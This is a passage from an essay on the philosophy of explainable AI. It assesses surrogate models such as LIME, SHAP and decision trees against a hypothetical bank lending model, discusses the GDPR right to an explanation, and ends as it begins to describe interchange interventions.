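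Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with Fleisher in principle but see a difference between surrogates and models in physics and economics. Physicists and economists choose what to leave out of a model, so they usually have a reasonable idea of how much the omissions matter. People who fit a surrogate do not know how the neural network turns inputs into outputs, so they cannot say how the surrogate simplifies it or when a feature the surrogate ignores might become important.

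LIME does differ in this way from the ideal gas law as physicists use it now, but the difference was smaller in the past. Boyle's law dates from the 1660s, long before anyone could have said what it left out about molecules. People could still use it because they could measure where it held and where it failed. The bank's staff are in a similar position, and their measurements are much easier to make. They also know some of what a linear surrogate leaves out, namely any curvature in the score and any case where the effect of one feature depends on another. They do not know in advance how large these effects are, but they can often find out for a given applicant with a few queries.

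Knoks and Raleigh's point is stronger when the black box has thousands of inputs, because people won't test a feature they don't suspect, and a surrogate that omits the feature gives them no reason to suspect it. The point is also strong for claims about a network's internal steps, which queries cannot settle. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) likewise finds that most surrogates in use lack rigorous assurance that they explain the original model.

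Some defenders of surrogates make a weaker claim than Fleisher's. As Knoks and Raleigh recount, Páez argued in 2019 that an explanation has to be true, so a surrogate cannot strictly explain a neural network's output, but that it could still give *objectual understanding*, a general grasp of how a thing works. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to study a bridge collapse gains this kind of understanding, even though relativity is more accurate. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly holds that surrogates can support a weak form of objectual understanding of the black box, but not an understanding of why it produced its outputs.

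### Durán's demand for a stated connection

Juan Manuel Durán's *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021) divides a scientific explanation into the thing to be explained, the thing that explains it and the relation between them, and applies this structure to AI in medicine. Knoks and Raleigh report that his objection to surrogates concerns the relation. An explanation drawn from a surrogate applies to the black box only if some formal connection links the two. Durán gives similarity and isomorphism (a match between the parts of one structure and the parts of another) as examples, and says that developers never specify the connection.

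Durán compares surrogates to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which put the Earth at the centre. It predicted when a planet would appear to reverse its course across the sky, but did not explain why. He thinks that typical surrogates likewise reproduce a neural network's classifications without explaining them.

Knoks and Raleigh agree that someone has to state the connection, and add that it needs limits because similarities are "too cheap and abundant". The age surrogate illustrates this because its R² of 0.99 is a precisely stated similarity to the wrong effect.

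*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a connection that would rule this surrogate out. Its authors ask whoever builds a surrogate to specify three things:

- the causal queries that it is supposed to answer about the black box, and how much each one matters
- the set of models from which the builder will choose it
- a measure of the discrepancy between its answers and the true ones.

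They then ask whether the queries could distinguish between the candidates. Ordinary applicants' scores hardly distinguish the age surrogate from the credit-history model, but a query that changes only age does.

This meets a good part of Durán's demand. The surrogate and the black box are connected by their agreement, within a stated error, on a stated list of questions. Income near £30,000 then has a better claim to explain the lending model's score than Ptolemy's circles had to explain the planets, because the staff can change the income and watch the score change. If Durán wants the surrogate's parts to correspond to parts of the network, the surrogate would also have to be mechanistically faithful.

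### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no objection to a surrogate, but says that his argument shows only what LIME aims for, not whether it succeeds. Her example of a failed idealisation comes from the Dutch health institute RIVM's model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the simplification was later dropped.

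Her framework, SIDEs, has five parts. The right-hand column applies them to the refused applicant.

| Part | Question | For the lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the explanation for? | Telling the applicant why the model refused |
| Practice | What way of idealising does it use, and what justifies that? | Minimalist idealisation: distort only what makes no difference |
| Ideals | What values govern the practice? | Naming few features, all of them difference-makers |
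| Rules | What test shows that a surrogate meets them? | The refusal stands without the omitted features |
| Presentation to users | Do people know what they are getting? | The letter says that the explanation is simplified and where it applies |

An idealisation succeeds if each part meets its standard and the parts fit together. A surrogate could therefore pass every technical test and still fail because a letter misled an applicant about the surrogate's limits.

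Most of the new work is in the rules. Sullivan assumes, as a working hypothesis, that explanation methods practise minimalist idealisation, and proposes three ways to test it:

- *Map*: the surrogate and the black box give the same output for every input.
- *Elimination*: removing any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's decision unchanged.
- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds for an input with a probability above some threshold.

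Each has a drawback. Map ignores which features the surrogate uses. It is also stricter than the physics that inspired it, since the ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas. Elimination takes features into account, but the staff have to test it again for each decision. Prob may be good enough for a developer looking for faults, but an applicant wants the actual reason for the refusal, not the most probable one.

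### The rules applied to correlated features

Suppose the credit-history model approves everyone with a score above the average, which is zero, and that scores and noise are normally distributed. The staff remove a feature by setting it to its average. The table compares three surrogates for this black box.

| Surrogate | Same decision as the black box | Applicants for whom elimination holds |
|---|---|---|
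| Credit history only (the black box itself) | 100% | 100% |
| Age only | 96.8% | 50% |
| Half credit history, half age | 98.4% | 100% |

The age surrogate fails map but passes its probabilistic version at a threshold of 95%. It fails elimination, because it treats credit history as irrelevant, but without credit history the black box gives everyone a score of zero and refuses them all, including the half it used to approve. Sullivan suggests that a surrogate may have to satisfy both map and elimination, and this example supports her.

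However, elimination has two gaps. Applicants whom the black box had already refused are still refused when the staff remove their credit history, so the age surrogate passes for them. The rule also doesn't specify what "removing" a feature means, and the result depends on this. If the staff replaced each credit history with a very long one, the black box would approve all the applicants it had refused, and the surrogate would fail.

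The mixed surrogate is more troubling because it passes the elimination test even though half its weight is on a feature that the black box does not use. Neither feature is marked as irrelevant, so there is nothing to remove. Elimination can detect that a surrogate omits an important feature, but not that it includes one with no effect on the black box. Rudin's example contains this second error, because race appears in the surrogate and not in the black box. To detect it, the staff need to run the test in reverse, changing each feature that is important in the surrogate and checking whether the black box's score changes. Sullivan's ideal of naming as few difference-makers as possible calls for such a test, though her elimination rule does not include it.

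### Sullivan's verdicts

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP both fail as minimalist idealisations. They fail the "map" criterion because, in a 2019 comparison she cites, even the best method agreed with its black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She thinks even 80% may be too low for a claim about causes. She knew of no experimental test for the "elimination" criterion, but small changes to an input can change these explanations greatly. People can also deliberately make the explanations misleading, which she takes as a further sign that the methods do not reliably identify what matters.

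The rule is so strict that the verdict on map is of limited interest. The verdict on elimination matters more, and better evidence supports it than she cites. Han and colleagues and Spieker and colleagues both altered features that explanations had ranked as unimportant, which is close to an elimination test. Their results give reason to distrust a low ranking, but the rule requires checking whether decisions flipped, and neither study did so.

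Sullivan argues that this criticism extends to counterfactual explanations, which idealise too even though they come straight from the black box, because a method has to pick a few cases from a huge number and leave out the rest. The main failure she finds is a mismatch with purpose. People use counterfactuals both to explain a decision and to give *recourse*, which means telling applicants what they could do to get a different decision.

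The two purposes call for different idealisations. To explain the refusal, the staff may ignore how income and other features depend on each other in real life, because only the lending model's behaviour matters. They can't ignore those dependencies when recommending recourse. If the applicant changed jobs to earn £33,400, and the lending model deducted 15 points for less than a year in a job, the score would be about 385, lower than before. Good recourse therefore needs a causal model of applicants' lives as well as a model of the software. A 2020 survey that Sullivan cites found that most recourse methods were not designed to provide a causal model. She thinks that a probabilistic method, which allows for imperfect causal knowledge, might succeed.

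Recourse advice can also hide the real reason for a refusal. If the biggest factor was the applicant's sex, no practical advice would mention it. Sullivan accepts such advice if the bank makes clear that it is a recommendation and not an explanation of why the application was refused.

These verdicts depend on the assumption that the methods are meant to be minimalist idealisations. Sullivan suggests the methods might work better as a set, with LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals each describing one aspect of the black box. Chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond in this way. But this would require a rule for combining the explanations when they conflict, and studies of users suggest several explanations at once can confuse people. She therefore thinks the approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

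### How often explanation methods disagree

Conflicts between explanations are common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

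Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Suppose one method lists income, debts and address as the three most important features, and another lists debts, income and credit history. The lists share two of their three features, so their *feature agreement* is 0.67. No feature has the same position in both, so their *rank agreement* is 0. *Sign agreement* counts the shared features whose effects have the same direction in both lists. *Rank correlation* compares the order of all the features and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

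They then compared the 15 possible pairs of six methods (LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods) on tables, news articles and pictures. For a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS's risk ratings from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of German credit records with 20 features. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs.

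Some of these measures need a baseline. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and two lists drawn at random would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, so a fairly high score there means little. Rank agreement can be misleadingly low, because one extra feature at the top of a list moves all the others down and can reduce the score to zero.

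Agreement between the methods varied on images. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same patches, while two of the gradient methods had a rank correlation of 0.001 when applied to single pixels.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For example, one may report the slope for income and another its total contribution. In Krishna and colleagues' study, the two gradient methods that estimate slopes agreed with each other, as did the two that estimate contributions, but the slopes consistently disagreed with the contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, alter inputs in the same way and apply the same rule for what the black box returns when a feature is absent. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output and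 divide the input into the same features.

Later work shows that a single method can also give different explanations for the same person. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and replaced people's exact ages with age bands. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the test, the SHAP explanation changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's values for age changed too, though in four of six tests by no more than they did when the researchers ran LIME again. LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than SHAP. An applicant's explanation might therefore depend on whether a bank's form asks for an exact age or an age band.

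What makes disagreement worse is less clear. Krishna and colleagues suspected that it grows with the complexity of the black box, since they found at least as much disagreement for neural networks as for logistic regression. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that agreement between explanations was only weakly and unsystematically related to properties of the data such as nonlinearity and interactions between features. It attributes part of the variation to how each method captures a model's behaviour.

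Few people have a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of cases, they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third, because its explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had faced such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measures such as fidelity. Intuition is a particularly poor guide because people examine a black box partly to find out whether it relies on something unexpected, such as the snow in the background of a wolf photo. A reader who prefers the intuitive explanation will tend to reject the one that reveals such a feature.

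Another response is to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the black box itself so that different methods explain it similarly. This could help if the training makes the black box simpler near each case. But *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), on systems that summarise text, discusses earlier warnings against treating agreement between methods as proof that they are valid.

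Fleisher regarded disagreement between explanations as a more practical problem than the rationalisation objection. In a later talk, according to the abstract in Central New York Humanities Corridor's *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, he argued that treating explanations as idealised models can "partially alleviate" the problem. This is plausible when the explanations answer different questions, but not when they contradict each other on the same question. One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. If both explanations are about what would happen to that applicant without the bankruptcy, at least one is wrong, and the bank can find out which by removing the bankruptcy from the application and running the model again.

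## Judging surrogates by what they are used for

The bank's staff study a surrogate to draw conclusions about the lending model. Several philosophers think one thing is a model of another because people can reason about the first to reach conclusions about the second. If so, perhaps we should judge a surrogate by whether its users reach the right conclusions and make good decisions, regardless of how closely it resembles the black box.

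### Models as things to reason with

The philosopher Chris Swoyer named this practice *surrogative reasoning* in 1991 and gave a structural explanation of it. Relations among the parts of a model correspond to relations among the parts of the target, so a user can work something out in the model and apply the result to the target. Swoyer lets some relations carry over in one direction only, so the correspondence can be weaker than an isomorphism (a perfect two-way correspondence).

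For example, suppose *g* is a straight line that rises with income, and applicants differ only in income. Whenever the lending model scores one applicant above another, so does *g*. But *g* also scores someone on £90,000 above someone on £70,000, when the lending model gives both 480 points. A user can therefore conclude from *g* that the lending model scores the higher earner at least as high as the other applicant, but not that it scores them higher.

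The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, revised 2026) describes several problems for structural accounts. Unrelated things, such as a pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit, can obey the same equation, so shared structure cannot determine which of them a model is about. If a model had to be isomorphic to its target, an inaccurate model would not be a model of it at all, which would disqualify any surrogate with less than 100% fidelity. Structuralists can answer both objections by adding a user who proposes the correspondence and may be mistaken. A third problem, how a physical thing such as a population of rabbits can have a mathematical structure, does not arise for surrogates because the black box is already a mathematical function.

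Mauricio Suárez's *inferential conception* does not require a model to share structure with its target. Instead, people must use the model in a way that directs them to the target, and the model must allow competent, informed users to draw specific conclusions about the target. The second condition rules out a salt shaker that someone has simply declared to stand for Madagascar, because nobody can learn about Madagascar from it. The conclusions may be false, so a bad model still counts as a model. Suárez thinks there is nothing deeper to say about representation, but the philosopher Gabriele Contessa objects that this leaves it a mystery how users arrive at their conclusions.

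The age surrogate, which scored people by age although the black box used only their credit history, meets both of Suárez's conditions. The staff use it as a model of the black box, and it lets them conclude that the black box penalises the young. Suárez's account correctly classifies it as a surrogate but does not help us decide which conclusions to believe.

Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in their book *Scientific Representation*, fill the gap with what they call the DEKI account, after its four parts:

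- *Denotation*: the model stands for the target.
- *Exemplification*: the model has certain properties that its users treat as significant.
- *Keying-up*: a key converts those properties into properties the target might have.
- *Imputation*: users ascribe the converted properties to the target, rightly or wrongly.

A map is the easiest case. At a scale of 1:50,000, four centimetres between two villages represents two kilometres on the ground. Map-readers don't treat the folds in the paper as significant, so the folds don't represent anything about the terrain.

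### A key for a three-leaf tree

Suppose the staff extract this decision tree from the lending model:

- income below £33,000: refuse
- income of £33,000 or more and debts above £10,000: refuse
- income of £33,000 or more and debts of £10,000 or less: approve

They test it on 1,000 randomly chosen applications that they kept out of the fitting. The tree agrees with the lending model on 380 of the 400 applications in the first leaf, 160 of the 200 in the second and 372 of the 400 in the third, so its fidelity is 91.2%. Our applicant earns £30,000, owes £8,000 and scores 390 points, ten short of approval. Here is a key for the tree:

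| Property of the tree | Claim about the lending model | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The first leaf refuses | It refuses about 95% of applicants who earn less than £33,000 | Yes, for the same population |
| The second leaf refuses | It refuses about 80% of the applicants in that leaf | Yes, for the same population |
| The first split is at £33,000 | It would approve our applicant at £33,000 | No: the score would be 399, one point short |
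| Income comes first | It considers income first, or gives it the most weight | No: the order depends on how the algorithm grew the tree |
| Credit history is absent | It ignores credit history | No: a tree with two splits has no room for a third feature |
| Everyone in a leaf gets the same output | It gives them all similar scores | No: a leaf can contain scores of 200 and 399 |

Only the first two readings follow from the fidelity scores. The staff can add others by testing them on the lending model. For example, after one query they could add that the model would approve our applicant at £33,400.

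The same surrogate can be accurate under one key and inaccurate under another. The age surrogate is very accurate if the key converts only its outputs into approximate scores, but badly wrong if the key also converts its input into the feature that the black box uses. People who receive a surrogate without a key must supply their own, and many will take everything in the tree literally. Durán complained that developers never state the connection between a surrogate and its black box, and a written key would be one way to state it.

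### Adequacy for purpose

A key sets out what users may conclude, but not which conclusions they need. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, starts from the user's goal. Scientists usually know from the outset that a model is false in places, so Parker thinks it misguided to test whether the model is true. They should test whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, which Parker defines in two ways:

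- A model is adequate in one instance of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose.

A type of use includes the users, their method and the circumstances. In one of Parker's examples, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center run a model, by a set method and in normal conditions, to predict whether the sea will rise to a dangerous level within 48 hours. A model can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with its target. Its equations may be very accurate but too complex for the people who need an explanation, or it may amplify errors that a better method of preparing the data would have avoided.

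Suppose a clerk at the bank wants to warn customers before they apply if a refusal is likely, and being right 85% of the time is good enough. The three-leaf tree is almost certainly adequate for this. It is not adequate for telling refused customers what salary they would need, as our applicant's missing point shows. Its fidelity score is the same for both tasks. The tree might fail even at the first task if the bank published it on its website, because customers could misread it.

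A bank that sends thousands of letters needs the second definition, because the first counts lucky successes. If an applicant who was told "your income was too low" gets a large raise and then the loan, the letter was adequate under the first definition even if the staff had picked the reason at random.

Parker also allows a purpose to include limits on how it is achieved. For example, a user may need predictions that are correct for roughly the right reasons. Regulators often have a purpose of this kind, and the age surrogate does not serve it despite an R² of 0.99.

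Evaluators can sometimes test a model's adequacy directly by trying it in a sample of its intended uses, but often this isn't possible. Parker discusses a fast model of the Rhine delta that was used to rank water policies up to 2100 under several climate scenarios, at most one of which will happen. Its evaluators had to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well it matched past observations and the results of more complex models. They also counted in its favour that it was fast and transparent to the people affected. The bank is better placed to test directly, because it can run any application through the lending model today.

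Some critics worry that evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a model is adequate. Parker replies that evaluators can look for a less demanding purpose that is still of interest. For example, a climate model that can't predict warming to within a stated margin may still show what could happen. Similarly, a bank whose tree is too unreliable for letters to customers could use it to choose which applications to examine more closely.

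### Páez's argument

Páez reaches a similar view about *toy surrogates*, which are global surrogates simple enough for people without technical training, such as short rule lists and small decision trees. He argues by elimination:

1. Toy surrogates are highly idealised, so we might expect one of the usual justifications of idealisation to apply to them.
2. They are not Galilean idealisations, whose missing detail scientists expect to restore later, because restoring all the detail of a toy surrogate would only return the black box.
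3. They are not minimalist idealisations (Páez calls these Aristotelian), which have to contain the real difference-makers, because many different surrogates fit the same black box equally well.
4. They do not share the black box's structure, because they may be a different kind of algorithm and use different features.
5. The modeller's intentions make a surrogate a model *of* the black box, but do not explain why it is worth having.
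6. Its value therefore lies in helping people to use and manipulate the black box. They can predict what it would do with other inputs and find changes that would alter its output.

Restoring some of the omitted detail can be informative, although step 2 is right that restoring all of it would defeat the purpose. For instance, adding debts to the income-only surrogate corrected its figure for income and left it easy to read. The staff could also grow the three-leaf tree to seven leaves and see which readings still hold. As Luo and Chua argued, scientists can check an idealisation without undoing it. So Páez shows that nobody plans to remove a toy surrogate's distortions, but this doesn't rule out justifying them by comparing the surrogate with a more detailed model.

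Step 3 has a bigger gap. Páez says that so many surrogates are possible because there is no known ground truth that they must match. But whether the lending model's output changes with credit history is a fact the staff can test. The credit-history model had close surrogates both with and without its real difference-maker, which shows that a good fit can't identify the minimalist idealisations, but not that no such idealisations exist.

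Some of Páez's evidence for step 3 also concerns a different kind of model. His examples of toy surrogates include rule lists for predicting strokes and a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial, both fitted to data about people rather than to the outputs of a black box. The checklist used only age and previous failures to appear in court, yet on a dataset of 165,000 cases it did about as well as random forests trained on 64 features. But two yes-or-no models that are each right in 80% of cases can still disagree in up to 40%, so a checklist as accurate as a forest may be a poor guide to what the forest would decide. Only his third example, the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes forest, is a surrogate in the strict sense.

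That tree also shows that users can manipulate a black box without achieving what they care about. Páez suggests that patients could use the tree to choose healthier habits. But because the tree has an odd branch about fungal nail infections, some patients could lower the forest's estimate by getting such a diagnosis, without becoming any less likely to develop diabetes. Páez accepts that surrogates do not supply this causal knowledge, and regards them as a first step towards it.

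He also holds that people need a global surrogate before they can reason properly about single decisions, because changing the inputs reveals only piecemeal correlations. For our applicant, though, the piecemeal result is more reliable, because querying the opaque model reveals what income would be enough and the surrogate tree does not.

### Whether success can be checked without fidelity

Páez still requires some fidelity. He says a toy surrogate must approximate its target's performance "to a reasonable degree", and in *Axe the X in XAI* he says that surrogates need only be "true enough" of their targets. He also wants user studies to show that people understand the surrogates.

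An obvious test of success is to give people the surrogate, describe some altered applications, and ask them to predict the black box's decision on each. Let *a* be the share of these questions on which the surrogate agrees with the black box, and *r* the share on which people read the surrogate correctly. If the decisions are yes or no, and misreadings are equally common whether or not the surrogate is right, people will answer correctly in a share

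s = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

of cases. The second term covers cases where someone misreads a wrong output and so gets the right answer by accident. Here are three invented surrogates:

| Surrogate | Agreement *a* | Correct readings *r* | Success *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Large tree | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Tree no better than a coin toss | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Páez is therefore right that a less faithful surrogate can be more useful, but clarity does not help if *a* is 0.5. The test also depends on fidelity in a more basic way, because the researchers must mark the answers by running the black box. The relevant fidelity is on the questions people need to ask, and it may be much lower than fidelity on ordinary applications.

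Many evaluations do not measure *r*. Páez cites a 2021 survey in which only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a user study. Bastani and colleagues, whose tree he relies on, did run one.

People can sometimes see that a surrogate works without comparing it with the black box. The age surrogate implies that a young applicant should wait a few years. An applicant who waits will also build up a longer credit history, so the score will rise and the advice will work. Someone who followed hundreds of such applicants would conclude that the surrogate was useful, and for this purpose it is. But a 50-year-old who relied on it after moving to a country where they had no credit history would expect approval and be refused. Success in one type of use is good evidence that the surrogate will keep working for that use, but poor evidence about which inputs the black box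 uses.

### A surrogate that must match every record

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, put agreement first and usefulness second. They build on *constructive empiricism*, a view that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. According to van Fraassen, science aims at theories that are right about what people can observe. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons, and work with it every day, without believing that electrons exist. Müller and colleagues apply this to surrogates of a fixed black box:

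- The surrogate must reproduce the black box's output on every recorded case, with no tolerance for error.
- When a new output contradicts the surrogate, its maintainers must revise it by a documented procedure until it matches every record again.
- The surrogate makes no claim about the reasoning hidden inside the black box.

Criteria such as simplicity only help to choose between surrogates that match all the records. The maintainers also keep the records and a revision history, so an auditor can trace each rule to the cases behind it. People get their explanations by querying this one source, which should reduce the conflicts that arise when each question goes to a different explanation method.

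Their algorithm, the Constructive Box Theoriser or CoBoT, builds rules in the form of boxes. A box is a range of values for each of a few features, together with an output, such as "income between £20,000 and £32,000: refuse". For each new case, the algorithm

1. obtains the black box's output
2. runs LIME on that output and keeps the features with the highest positive weights, up to three at first
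3. looks up the boxes that it has already built for exactly that set of features, and creates a new box around the case if there are none
4. does nothing if the case lies in a box with the right output
5. puts the case in a box of its own if it lies outside every box, then tries to merge this with a neighbouring box that has the same output, undoing any merger that would overlap another box
6. breaks up the box if the case lies in one with the wrong output, and merges the pieces again as far as it can.

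If two cases have the same values for the selected features but different outputs, three features are too few. CoBoT then allows one more and rebuilds everything from the stored records.

Suppose LIME selects only income for every applicant, and the records so far are refusals at £20,000, £25,000 and £32,000 and approvals at £35,000 and £50,000. CoBoT then has two boxes, "refuse" from £20,000 to £32,000 and "approve" from £35,000 to £50,000. A new refusal at £33,000 extends the first box to that income. If an applicant on £28,000 is then approved, perhaps because they have no debts, the first box is split into three: "refuse" from £20,000 to £25,000, "approve" at £28,000 alone, and "refuse" from £32,000 to £33,000.

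Müller and colleagues tried CoBoT on a small neural network that sorted abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements, such as shell size and weight. The network was right in 64% of validation cases. CoBoT processed 4,177 records, and 187 of them (4.5%) required an update. The final surrogate matched every record with only 20 boxes, spread over 16 sets of features. Two of the boxes contained one abalone each, and CoBoT never needed more than three features.

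The surrogate covers 4,177 records with only 20 boxes, partly because of how the algorithm uses LIME. Each box has one output, and the 20 boxes are divided among 16 feature sets, so at most four sets can have more than one box. For the other sets, of which there are at least 12, the selected features alone determine the class. Müller and colleagues noticed this pattern in a plot of the results. But LIME selected those features to explain a class that the network had already assigned. To find the right box for a new abalone, a user must first run the network and then LIME, so the surrogate can summarise and organise the network's decisions but can't predict them.

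Treating the LIME weights as observations is also strange. Müller and colleagues include them because many surrogates can match the same outputs, and additional data about the black box rule out some of them. But each set of weights is itself a local surrogate, and if a second run of LIME selects different features, the same abalone belongs in a different set of boxes.

### What agreement with past records says about the next case

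A list of all past applications and the lending model's decisions would match the records perfectly but would not help predict the model's decision on the next applicant. A surrogate's exact agreement with past decisions is evidence about new cases only if the surrogate is much simpler than the records it matches.

We can put a number on this. A surrogate that is wrong on a share ε of all cases matches *n* random records with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). At most 2^b different surrogates can be written in *b* bits. So the chance that any surrogate of that length is wrong on more than ε of cases and still matches every record is at most 2^b × e^(−εn). Setting this to 5% gives

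ε = (b ln 2 + ln 20) / n

With 95% confidence, a surrogate that matches all *n* records is wrong on at most this share of new cases from the same population. The table applies the formula to 4,177 records. The lengths are rough estimates that allow 12 bits for each threshold or boundary.

| Surrogate that matches all 4,177 records | Length (bits) | Largest error rate on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Three-leaf tree | 40 | 0.7% |
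| Twenty boxes with three features each | 1,600 | 27% |
| List of all the records | over 300,000 | no guarantee |

The limit for the boxes is a worst case and probably far too pessimistic, but it shows a drawback of requiring a perfect match. A three-leaf tree will seldom match thousands of records exactly, so the modeller has to lengthen the surrogate, and the longer it gets, the less a perfect match guarantees.

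The number of updates is better evidence. CoBoT received each abalone before the surrogate had adapted to it, and 95.5% of them fitted the surrogate as it then stood. A test on held-out cases would give similar information, but Müller and colleagues do not report one because they don't require the surrogate to generalise. In this respect they ask for less than van Fraassen, who held that an empirically adequate theory has to be right about everything observable, including what nobody has observed yet. By that standard, a surrogate that matches all past applications could still be inadequate if it fails on the next one.

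The framework would still improve on ordinary practice at the bank. The staff would notice every time the lending model's output contradicted their surrogate's, and two applicants in the same position would be more likely to get the same explanation. The staff would have to build a new surrogate whenever the vendor retrained the lending model.

### An explanation for a refused customer

Páez suggests that toy surrogates could help companies comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Legal scholars long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in its preamble, and *Data Governance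 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records the objection that the preamble is not binding.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled that there is such a right. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the score it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

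The judges held that the explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, and the system's complexity is no excuse for failing to explain it. The judges added that, for credit profiles, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result.

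The judgment does not discuss surrogates, but its words "actually applied" seem to rule out giving the applicant a surrogate as though it were the lending model. The three-leaf tree has a cut-off at £33,000 that the lending model lacks, and the age surrogate uses the wrong data. Müller and colleagues' framework would not be enough by itself, because its surrogates are not intended to describe the procedure inside the black box.

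But the judges also rejected full disclosure of the algorithm as an explanation, so an acceptable explanation has to leave things out. In Norton's terms, the bank could offer an approximation without disclosing the idealisation. Its staff might use a surrogate to find changes worth mentioning, test those changes on the lending model, and write, "With an income of £33,400, we would have approved you." This statement is true of the lending model, and the judges suggested that a statement of this kind could be sufficient. A high fidelity score could not replace the test. Dun & Bradstreet's information might have been right about most customers, but it contradicted the decision that this customer wanted to challenge.

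Telling the applicant which data the system used is harder, because neither a surrogate nor queries can establish this. The bank would need the vendor's list of inputs, which the vendor may regard as a trade secret. If so, according to the Court of Justice, the company must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the applicant receives.

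*Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR* criticises this procedure as burdensome and argues that the ruling, by excluding in-depth technical information, also makes people less able to assess such systems independently. An applicant who reads that £33,400 would have been enough cannot check it, but a data protection authority could ask the bank to run the application again at that figure, because the GDPR lets it demand whatever information it needs for its work.

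## Surrogates built from a network's internal workings

The bank can only run applications through the lending model and see the outputs, so it cannot see how the model reaches them. The developer can also record the value of every unit while the model runs, change some of the values and see what happens to the rest. This allows a stricter kind of surrogate, which has to match the model at intermediate steps as well as in its final output. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside neural networks, build such surrogates, mostly for language models.

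### Adding three numbers in two steps

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the basic test with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Consider two surrogates for it:

- Surrogate A adds *x* and *y*, then adds *z* to the result.
- Surrogate B adds *y* and *z*, then adds *x* to the result.

Both always return the right sum, so both have 100% fidelity and no query can distinguish them. They differ only in the intermediate sum.

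To test A, researchers pick a place in the network that might hold *x* + *y*. They run the network on one set of numbers, the *source*, and save the values at that place. Then they run it on another set, the *base*, and overwrite the values at the same place with the saved ones. This procedure is called an *interchange intervention*. If the place holds *x* + *y*, the network should return the source's *x* + *y* plus the base's *z*.

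For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), A predicts 9 + 3 = 12. B's intermediate sum is *y* + *z*, so B predicts 1 + 12 = 13. The table assumes that the network adds *x* and *y* first.

| Test | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Swap from (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Swap from (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Agreement with the network over all possible swaps | | 100% | 6.7% |

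The second row, which uses the numbers from Geiger and colleagues' illustration, does not distinguish the two surrogates. They make the same prediction whenever *x* and *z* change by the same amount between base and source, which happens in 6.7% of all pairs of single-digit inputs. One well-chosen swap is enough to reject B at this place. To reject B altogether, the researchers would have to try every other place that might hold *y* + *z*.

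An easier method is to use a *probe*, a small model trained to predict *x* + *y* from the values at some place in the network. But Geiger and colleagues show with a simple network that a probe can predict the sum from values that have no effect on the output. An interchange intervention avoids this problem because it changes the values and measures the effect on the output.

### Causal abstraction

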